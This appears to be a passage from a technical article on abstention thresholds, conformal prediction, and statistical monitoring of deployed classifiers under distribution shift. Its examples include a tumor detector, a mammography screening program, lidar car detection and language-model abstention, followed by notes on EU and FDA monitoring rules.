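$$\text{coverage}=P(g(x)\ge\tau),\qquad \text{risk}=P(f(x)\ne y\mid g(x)\ge\tau)$$

The *risk–coverage curve* plots one against the other as $\tau$ changes.

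Suppose the detector makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases. A threshold that defers 200 cases containing 50 of the errors leaves 30 errors in 800, so the risk falls from 8% to 3.75%. Deferring 200 cases at random would remove about 16 errors and leave the risk at about 8%. The gain depends on how well the score ranks the cases. A perfect ranking would put all 80 errors among the 200 deferred cases.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) analyzes the gap between a real model and this ideal. Recalibrating the scores hardly reduces the gap, because the usual methods rescale them without changing their order. A better ranking requires new information, such as the model's features or the disagreement among several models.

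If pathologists are wrong on 10% of the 200 deferred cases, which are harder than average, they add 20 errors, for a total of 50 in 1,000. That is still fewer than the 80 errors without deferral, because the detector was wrong on 25% of the deferred cases. But if the next 100 cases in the ranking contain only 8 of the detector's errors, a pathologist who is wrong on 10% of them would make 10, so deferring them would take more time and add two errors. At three minutes per case, the first 200 already take ten hours.

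### Setting the threshold on labeled cases

The observed risk of 3.75% comes from a sample, and the true risk could be higher. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a procedure that allows for this:

1. Take labeled cases that played no part in training, and choose the highest risk the hospital will tolerate.
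2. Start with a strict threshold, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit for the risk from the binomial distribution.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before the limit exceeds the tolerated risk.

With 30 errors in 800 cases, the observed error rate is 3.75%, but the 95% upper limit is about 5.1%. A hospital that tolerates an error rate of up to 5% would therefore need a slightly stricter threshold.

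The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested what happens when they don't, using networks that detect cars in laser scans of the road. They set a threshold with a similar procedure to limit the share of wrong detections among those accepted, then applied it unchanged in other conditions. The share exceeded the limit in some shifts to far distances and to rain. In rain, the score still ranked correct detections above wrong ones as well as before, so checking the ranking would not have revealed the problem. The thresholds that kept the share within the limit rejected most of the correct detections.

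These results treat every frame as independent, although frames from the same drive are very similar. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two datasets was large enough to show that any limit held. Showing that a 5% limit holds would take about 60 recordings, even if none contained a wrong detection.

The same problem occurs in medicine. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial of Google's mammography system at 12 sites revealed a distribution shift and that the threshold needed recalibration.

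### Training the abstention rule on shifted data

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) shows why one threshold works badly for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The paper's model was trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, such as questions about news articles. When the model's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the others. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. Refusing every unfamiliar question would also discard many correct answers, since the model got 40% to 50% of them right in most collections.

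A second model, called a *calibrator*, predicted whether the first one would be right. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the first model's five highest probabilities. One version was trained on SQuAD alone, and another on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from a shifted collection, which was always different from the one used in the test.

| Basis for abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
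|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and shifted data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having a calibrator at all, and the shifted data added two or three points. This data helped more when it resembled the test collection. The coverage figures come from the test data's own curve, so they show that the ranking improved but not that a threshold chosen in advance would have kept accuracy at 80%.

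The developer of the tumor detector could train a calibrator on slides from the fourth hospital, which weren't used to train the detector. When Kamath and colleagues had labeled data from the actual target, they got better results by adding it to the main model's training set than by training the calibrator on it.

### Which inputs a model can handle in a new domain

A team with no shifted data has to set the threshold on source data and hope that the score reacts sensibly to the new domain. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested nine scores with nine models on 32 shifts. They set each threshold to accept 95% of source images. The target images that pass the threshold form the model's *competence region*.

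The table compares the model's top probability with a score based on the distance from an image's features to their nearest neighbors in the training data. The figures are medians over models and target domains.

| Image collection | Score | Target images accepted | Accuracy gained by abstaining | Accuracy relative to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | Distance | 37% | +32 points | −8 points |
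| Wildlife cameras | Top probability | 85% | +4 | −38 |
| Photos, art, cartoons and sketches | Distance | 66% | +11 | 0 |
| Photos, art, cartoons and sketches | Top probability | 84% | +7 | −4 |
| Everyday objects in four styles | Distance | 82% | +8 | −13 |
| Everyday objects in four styles | Top probability | 84% | +8 | −12 |

On the wildlife photos, the distance score made the model far more accurate by rejecting almost two thirds of the images, but this doesn't mean that the score ranks images better. Müller and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage for the first two collections. At a given coverage, the model was about as accurate with ViM, another feature-based score, as with a score based only on its outputs. The main advantage of feature-based scores is that a threshold set on source data rejects more images when the domain is less familiar. These scores also did better when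 the target contained classes missing from training.

Inside the competence region, no model trained with a robustness objective was consistently more accurate than one with ordinary training (ERM).

A hospital that plans for the detector to defer 5% of cases could therefore see it defer 60%. Deferring that many would be the right response to an unfamiliar scanner, but only if enough pathologists are available.

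### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* comes with a guarantee that holds for any model and any data distribution. It outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability $1-\alpha$. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the standard procedure:

1. Take $n$ labeled cases that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the model's probability for the correct label.
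3. Sort the scores, and let $q$ be the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every label with a probability of at least $1-q$.

With 500 cases and $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ is the 451st smallest score. If $q=0.7$, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A patch with an 85% probability of tumor gets the single label "tumor". One with a 60% probability gets both labels, and the detector passes it to a pathologist.

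The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the 500 cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the 501 ranks, so it is among the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, or just over 90%.

This is an average over all patches, including those the detector defers. If half of all patches get both labels, their sets always contain the true label, so every error falls in the other half. The detector could then be wrong on 20% of the patches it decides alone. To limit this error rate (the selective risk), the team should use the binomial procedure instead.

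Conformal prediction can also give a separate guarantee for each class if the team computes $q$ separately from tumor patches and from healthy ones. These guarantees still hold when class frequencies change, as long as the distribution of images within each class stays the same.

A new stain does break exchangeability. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each labeled case by the density ratio $w(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$. Case $i$ then counts for a share

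$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

of the total, where $x$ is the new case, and $q$ is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach $1-\alpha$. If the new case's own share is above $\alpha$, they never do. The set then includes every label, and the detector abstains.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with a simulated covariate shift. Prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 82.2% of the time after the shift. Weighting with the true density ratio raised this to 90.8%, and weighting with an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%. They estimated the ratio as the odds $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$ from the same kind of source-or-target classifier that Cai and colleagues use, which needs no target labels. But the airfoil data have only five input variables, and estimating a density ratio for images is much harder.

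Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common approximation for the effective number of labeled cases:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

If 25 of 500 source patches have a dark stain but half of the patches at the new hospital do, reweighting the source patches to match the new hospital gives each dark patch a weight of 10 and each other patch about 0.53. This reduces the effective sample size from 500 to about 95.

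The weights can't correct for differences in how hospitals label the same image. Setting the threshold on the audit sample is simpler and also covers that case. If the detector answers 160 of the sample's 200 patches and gets six wrong, the 95% upper limit on its selective risk at the new hospital is about 7%. This limit is looser than the one from 800 source cases, but it applies to the hospital where the detector will be used.

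### Patients for whom abstention makes things worse

A lower average risk can hide a higher risk for some patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary models on five datasets with known shortcuts. One model judged how two sentences relate. When it answered only half of its cases, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On the CelebA portraits, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

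Abstention removes unsure answers, whether right or wrong, and keeps confident ones. Suppose the tumor detector treats pale tissue as healthy, so it is often confidently wrong about pale tumors. Out of every 100 patients in each group, it might do the following:

| Group | Confident and right | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Confident and wrong | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on confident cases |
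|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients | 69 | 24 | 6 | 1 | 93% | 99% |
| Pale tumors | 11 | 29 | 37 | 23 | 40% | 32% |

If one patient in ten has a pale tumor, overall accuracy rises from 88% to 95%, but the detector now misjudges two thirds of the pale tumors it still decides alone. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Even groups that start above 50% can fall further behind the others.

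As a remedy, they trained the model to minimize the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss. Accuracy without abstention became more similar across groups, and abstaining then helped all of them. This method requires group labels during training. If the training data lacks them, the hospital can still report coverage and risk separately for each stain, scanner and patient group in the audit sample before it accepts a threshold.

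### A screening program that clears and flags cases

The largest test of such a rule in medical practice is PRAIM, a study of breast cancer screening in Germany. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists normally read each examination independently. The AI system used two thresholds to tag the least suspicious examinations as normal and to raise an alert if a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious to be clear. It abstained on examinations between the two thresholds.

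Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the system. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The rate of women called back for more tests was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the system and 38.3 without it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The system tagged 56.7% of all examinations as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them, or 1.6% of all the cancers detected. In a simulation where nobody read those examinations, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate was 15% lower.

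This is good evidence that a well-placed threshold can save a lot of work, but it has gaps. Eisemann and colleagues didn't assign examinations at random, and they had to adjust their analysis because some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations with the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. About 60% of the additional cancers, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were an early form that may never become invasive. Cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed will show up only in later follow-up.

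The tag may also have changed how carefully radiologists looked. They found a cancer in about one in 7,700 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group, but in about one in 4,300 in the other group. Their choice of viewer or excessive trust in the tag could explain the difference. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a normal-tagged examination and 30 seconds for one without a tag or alert.

The thresholds came from earlier German screening data, which are probably similar to the data in the study. The target was to tag 60% of cases as normal, and the actual share was close to that. A hospital in another country can't assume that the same thresholds would bring it as close to the target.

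### Abstention in language models

Language models can abstain by saying that they don't know, but how often current models do so varies widely. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them decline to choose. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0%. A reliable model should nearly always abstain when a wrong option replaces the right one, but the rates rose by at most 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically clear for only two models. A model's abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of whether it can tell when an answer is missing.

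*PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. The models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a term meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Such a model may have a stricter threshold, which only moves it along the risk–coverage curve, without being better at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct.

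Refusals can also make an error rate look better than it is. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of responses with an invented package, 2.15%, but it refused 31.51% of the prompts. Among the prompts it didn't refuse, the share was about 3.1%. Of the packages each model mentioned, GPT-5.4-mini also had the highest share of invented names. Anyone comparing models should ask for coverage along with the error rate.

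More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model abstain when it should. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but often don't abstain when it isn't. This suggests training a probe on the model's activations and applying the abstention threshold to the probe's score instead of to what the model writes.

### Confident errors and late help

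No threshold on a score can remove errors that have the highest scores. Suppose 10 of the detector's 30 remaining errors and 600 of its correct answers have a confidence above 99%. Catching those 10 errors with a threshold would mean sending nearly every case to a pathologist. Finding them requires either a different source of information, such as a second stain, or having people check some of the accepted cases.

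Abstention also requires a fallback that is ready in time. A pathologist can review an uncertain slide the next day, but a car moving at 15 meters per second travels 45 meters if a remote assistant takes three seconds to answer. In the laser-scan study, each correct detection that the threshold rejected left a real car out of the motion planner's input. A vehicle therefore needs a default action for uncertain cases, such as slowing down, and that action must be safe in traffic.

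The hospital should also decide in advance what happens when there are more deferred slides than pathologists can read. If the staff lower the threshold to clear the backlog, they will accept the detector's least certain answers just when a new scanner or stain has made those answers less reliable. It is safer to let the slides wait, or to go back to reading them without the detector, while someone finds out what has changed.

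## Monitoring for harmful shift after release

A sudden rise in deferred slides may be the first sign that a hospital has changed its scanner or stain. But it doesn't show whether the detector makes more mistakes on the slides it still classifies itself, because inputs can change without reducing accuracy. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same, for example when pathologists adopt a new definition of a positive case. The hospital therefore has to monitor both inputs and accuracy. Unlabeled images are enough to detect a change in the inputs, but detecting a fall in accuracy requires labels or strong assumptions.

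### Detecting a change in the inputs

A *two-sample test* measures how much two sets of data differ, and how often a difference that large would arise by chance if both sets came from the same distribution. That probability is the *p-value*. Such tests work poorly on raw pixels, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of first reducing each image to a few numbers. The best one overall used the classifier's own outputs:

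1. Run the classifier on held-out source images and on recent images.
2. For each class, compare the distributions of its predicted probability in the two sets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, $\max_z|F_S(z)-F_T(z)|$.
3. Raise an alarm if the p-value for any class is below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. The division keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

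Another option is a *domain classifier* like the one used to compute the proxy distance. If it can distinguish held-out source images from recent ones better than chance, the inputs have changed.

Rabanser and colleagues simulated many shifts in two collections of small images, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often each method detected them:

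| Recent images | Classifier's outputs | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

Some shifts were hard to detect at any sample size. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected faint noise only 10% of the time. Its detection rate for missing examples of one class rose from 7% with 200 images to 70% with 10,000.

With very large samples, a test for shift can raise an alarm over a harmless change. Suppose the new images are slightly brighter, so that a domain classifier can distinguish them from the old ones with 51% accuracy. With 100 held-out images, the classifier would need at least 59 correct answers to raise an alarm, so the change would usually go unnoticed. With 100,000 images, about 50.3% is enough, and an alarm is almost certain, even if the tumor detector is as accurate as before.

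Tests can also detect shifts in real data that don't reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits usually treated as randomly divided. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another collection, the source images showed objects from one side and the target images showed them from the other. The tests clearly detected this difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall.

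A small p-value is evidence that something has changed, not that the change is large or harmful. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and testing the model on those. This took labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. But accuracy on these images may be lower than on the rest because they are the most unusual.

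### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital with no labels can try to estimate the detector's error rate from its confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* introduces a method called *average thresholded confidence* (ATC):

1. Compute the model's confidence $g(x)$ on labeled, held-out source images, and its error rate $\varepsilon_S$ on the same images.
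2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the share of source images with confidence below $t$ equals that error rate, so that $P_S(g(x)<t)=\varepsilon_S$.
3. Use the share of target images below the same threshold, $P_T(g(x)<t)$, as the estimate of the target error rate.

Suppose the detector is wrong on 70 of 1,000 source patches, and exactly 70 patches have a confidence below 0.74. If 800 of this month's 5,000 unlabeled patches fall below 0.74, ATC estimates an error rate of 16%. ATC assumes only that the number of patches below the threshold still matches the number of errors at the new hospital. The 70 source patches below the threshold don't have to be the ones the detector got wrong.

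This assumption fails when the detector makes errors with high confidence. If it assigns a high tumor probability to dark healthy tissue, those patches score above the threshold and ATC counts them as correct.

The paper's tests first rescaled the model's confidence to match its accuracy on source data. With entropy as the confidence score, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural shifts of ImageNet and 2.7 points on land-use images. Average errors were much larger, from 6.6 to 18.3 points, on four benchmarks where the target contained new subtypes of familiar classes, such as kinds of animals missing from the training data.

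Baek and colleagues compare several models instead. The share of images on which two models give the same answer is their *agreement*, which anyone can compute without labels. When the source and target accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$. A team can therefore fit the line to agreements and use it to convert source accuracy into target accuracy:

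$$\Phi^{-1}(A_T)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S)+b$$

If the agreements give a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2, a detector with 93% source accuracy should have a target accuracy of about 84%. A more accurate version also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the target images. A team that has trained only one network can use copies of it saved during training as the other models.

Baek and colleagues tested this version and ATC on the same shifts. In the table, an $R^2$ of 1 means that the agreements lie exactly on a line, and the last two columns give the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points:

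| Shift | $R^2$ of the agreement line | Agreement method | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Land use | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Animal species | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumors | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

Neither method works well on the tumor patches. An average error of 5.5 points would hide a rise in the error rate from 8% to 12%. The agreement method at least gives a warning, because a team can see without labels that the points don't lie on a line. But this warning relies on a pattern in past experiments, and no statistic from unlabeled images, including agreement, can reveal a new labeling rule.

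### One set of images, two error rates

No label-free method can work for every shift, because the same unlabeled data can be consistent with different error rates. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* illustrates this with two overlapping bell curves.

Suppose half of the source patches contain tumor, 90% of tumor patches are dark, and 30% of healthy patches are dark. The detector flags every dark patch, so its error rate is 20%. Overall, 60% of source patches are dark. After release, this share drops to 42%, which could have happened in either of two ways:

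- **Tumors have become rarer.** If 20% of patches now contain tumor and each class looks the same as before, the share of dark patches is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. The error rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 26%.
- **Dark patches have become rarer, but mean the same as before.** In the source, 25% of dark patches are healthy and 12.5% of pale ones contain tumor. If that is still true, the error rate is 0.42 × 0.25 + 0.58 × 0.125, or about 18%.

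The detector has become worse in the first case and better in the second, but the source data and the unlabeled new patches are identical in both. Any method that uses only these data therefore gives the same accuracy estimate in both cases and must be wrong in at least one. The general proof uses the same idea. If two different relations between images and labels fit everything the team knows, some classifier's accuracy depends on which relation is true.

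### Testing audited cases as they arrive

Alternatively, pathologists can keep labeling a small random sample of the cases that the detector decides alone. Suppose the hospital tolerates an error rate of 8% and audits 50 cases a week. It could run an ordinary significance test every week on all the cases audited so far, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated such testing with a designed false-alarm rate of 10%. The rate stayed within 10% with one planned check but soon exceeded it with repeated checks. Dividing the 10% among all the checks keeps the overall rate within the limit, but makes the test slower to detect a real problem.

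Podkopaev and Ramdas use a lower confidence bound on the error rate after release that is valid at every check simultaneously. They raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the source error rate plus a tolerance chosen in advance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm then stays below a chosen limit, however often the team checks. Labels can arrive late or in batches, and a shift that leaves the error rate within the tolerance counts as harmless. When they added fog to photos, for example, only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

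Their most sensitive bounds come from a kind of betting, and a simple version works for a fixed limit of 8%. The hospital starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate has risen to 12%. After each audited case, it multiplies its wealth by

$$\frac{0.12}{0.08}=1.5\ \text{ if the detector was wrong},\qquad \frac{0.88}{0.92}\approx 0.957\ \text{ if it was right}$$

If the true error rate is 8%, the average factor is 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 0.957 = 1, so the hospital can't expect to gain. The probability that its wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the true error rate is 12%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

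$$0.12\ln\frac{0.12}{0.08}+0.88\ln\frac{0.88}{0.92}\approx 0.0095$$

per case. Since $\ln 20\approx 3.0$, reaching 20 takes about 315 cases. The wealth usually overshoots 20 a little and the labels arrive weekly, so the average delay is about seven weeks. Chance makes a big difference. About half of the time the alarm comes within five or six weeks, but roughly one time in 20 it takes more than 18.

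If the detector classifies 1,000 cases a week, a rise of four percentage points causes 280 additional errors in seven weeks. Auditing 100 cases a week would roughly halve the delay in detecting the rise. The delay depends even more on the size of the rise. With a bet suited to the new rate, the hospital would detect a rise to 16% in two or three weeks, but would need about 25 weeks to detect a rise to 10%.

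The hospital doesn't know the new error rate in advance, but it can divide its starting wealth equally among bets on 10%, 12%, 16% and 24%. The bet on 12% then has to grow by a factor of 80 to reach 20 on its own, which takes about ten weeks on average.

A bet that starts at release also loses wealth for as long as the detector works well. After a year with an error rate of 6%, so little wealth would be left that detecting a rise to 12% would take about two years. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test reaches its threshold. If the hospital starts a new bet each week and sets the threshold at 100, false alarms will be at least 100 weeks apart on average. Detecting a rise to 12% then takes about ten weeks.

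All these figures assume independent cases and correct labels, so the hospital should audit one case per patient and include slides the detector classified as healthy. Auditors who can see the detector's output and tend to trust it will miss some of its errors, which will delay the alarm or prevent it.

### Betting on how unusual the cases are

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitors for shift by betting on how unusual each new labeled case is compared with earlier ones. It scores each case, for example by the size of the model's error, and ranks that score among the earlier scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and no betting strategy gains on average.

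A simple version of this test would also raise alarms about harmless changes in the inputs. *WATCH* avoids many of these alarms by estimating how the mix of inputs has changed and reweighting the earlier cases to match, as in weighted conformal prediction. When Prinster and colleagues slightly brightened some of the images in a test set, only the simple version raised an alarm. *WATCH* did raise an alarm when they severely corrupted more of the images.

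A second bet that uses only the inputs helps find the cause. If both bets gain a lot, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the main bet gains, the relation between input and label has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues compared detection delays on three tabular datasets with simulated concept shift, limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1%. *WATCH* needed 116, 190 and 173 labeled cases on average, while the sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537, 603 and 803. The difference was much smaller when both methods restarted regularly: *WATCH* then needed 102, 156 and 143 cases on average, and the other method needed 111, 154 and 193.

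The scores can change while the error rate stays below 8%, so a faster alarm isn't necessarily better for the hospital. A hospital with a clear limit on errors should test the error rate directly. *WATCH* is a useful addition when the team also wants an early warning and a first guess at the cause.

### Responding to an alarm

The combination of results from the two kinds of monitoring suggests where to look first:

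| Inputs | Audited error rate | Likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Within the limit | A harmless change, or too few labels so far | Audit more of the unusual cases and keep the detector |
| No clear change | Above the limit | A new definition of the label, or a change the input test can't detect | Compare labeling rules and have a second pathologist check the errors |
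| Changed | Above the limit | A software fault or an unfamiliar kind of input | Limit the detector's use and inspect the most unusual images |

The hospital should decide before release who has the authority to act on an alarm, because a committee that first meets afterward adds to a delay that is already several weeks long. A sensible order of actions is:

1. **Protect patients.** Raise the abstention threshold, or return to reading every slide without the detector. A higher threshold is enough only if the audited errors have low confidence.
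2. **Investigate.** Check the scanner settings, the export software and the audit labels before blaming the model. Compare error rates by scanner, stain and patient group.
3. **Roll back if the software changed.** If the alarm followed an update of the detector, the previous version is probably safer. If the hospital bought a new scanner, the previous version will probably have the same problem.
4. **Collect labels.** A new random sample measures how large the problem is, and a targeted sample of the failing cases provides training data.
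5. **Recalibrate or retrain, then test on new cases.** The weekly bets should start again with the repaired version.

Retraining comes last because it can make the problem worse. If an export program caused the shift by resizing the images, retraining fits the detector to the faulty images, and repairing the program later will cause another shift.

### When outsiders find the failure

The school district's cameras in Austin supplied the evidence that Waymo's cars were handling stopped school buses badly, which shows how much detecting a failure can depend on who records the errors. Monitoring the inputs might not have helped, because the cars may have had this problem from the beginning, leaving no change to detect. A fixed limit on the error rate can reveal this kind of failure, but only if someone labels enough of the rare encounters with school buses.

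In medicine, a similar failure may never become public. Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that more than 1,600 FDA-authorized AI devices are available in the US, but that regulators have no central way to track how they perform in use. Until now, finding failures has depended on fragmented reporting inside hospitals. Researchers found the shift in the Google mammography trial because they were running a study, which most hospitals with an installed detector are not doing.

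### What regulators require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. The provider has to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The article doesn't prescribe a statistical test or a maximum time for detecting a problem.

These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them for many high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety legislation. The original Act put medical devices in the second group, so the later date probably applies to the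 tumor detector, but its manufacturer should check the amended list. The EU's separate rules for medical devices already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

In the US, the FDA's general guidance on monitoring AI devices is still a draft, published in January 2025. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the draft recommends how and when manufacturers should describe their plans for monitoring performance in applications to sell a device. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The change control plans that the FDA already accepts cover planned modifications, not how to notice that an unmodified detector has become less accurate.

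In September 2025, the FDA also asked for practical ways to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use, and to detect, assess and reduce changes in it over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (In Compliance Magazine) lists "monitoring triggers and response protocols" among its topics, which would include the choice of an error limit and the steps after an alarm. In August 2026, the FDA also asked for comments on monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

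The agency has hired ECRI, a US patient-safety organization, to build a nationwide surveillance system for clinical AI. Yesil reports that participating hospitals will supply data for public dashboards and independent evaluations. Recruitment runs until March 2027, and the project will analyze about 12 months of data from devices in use. A hospital that installs a detector before those results appear will have to rely on its own audits.
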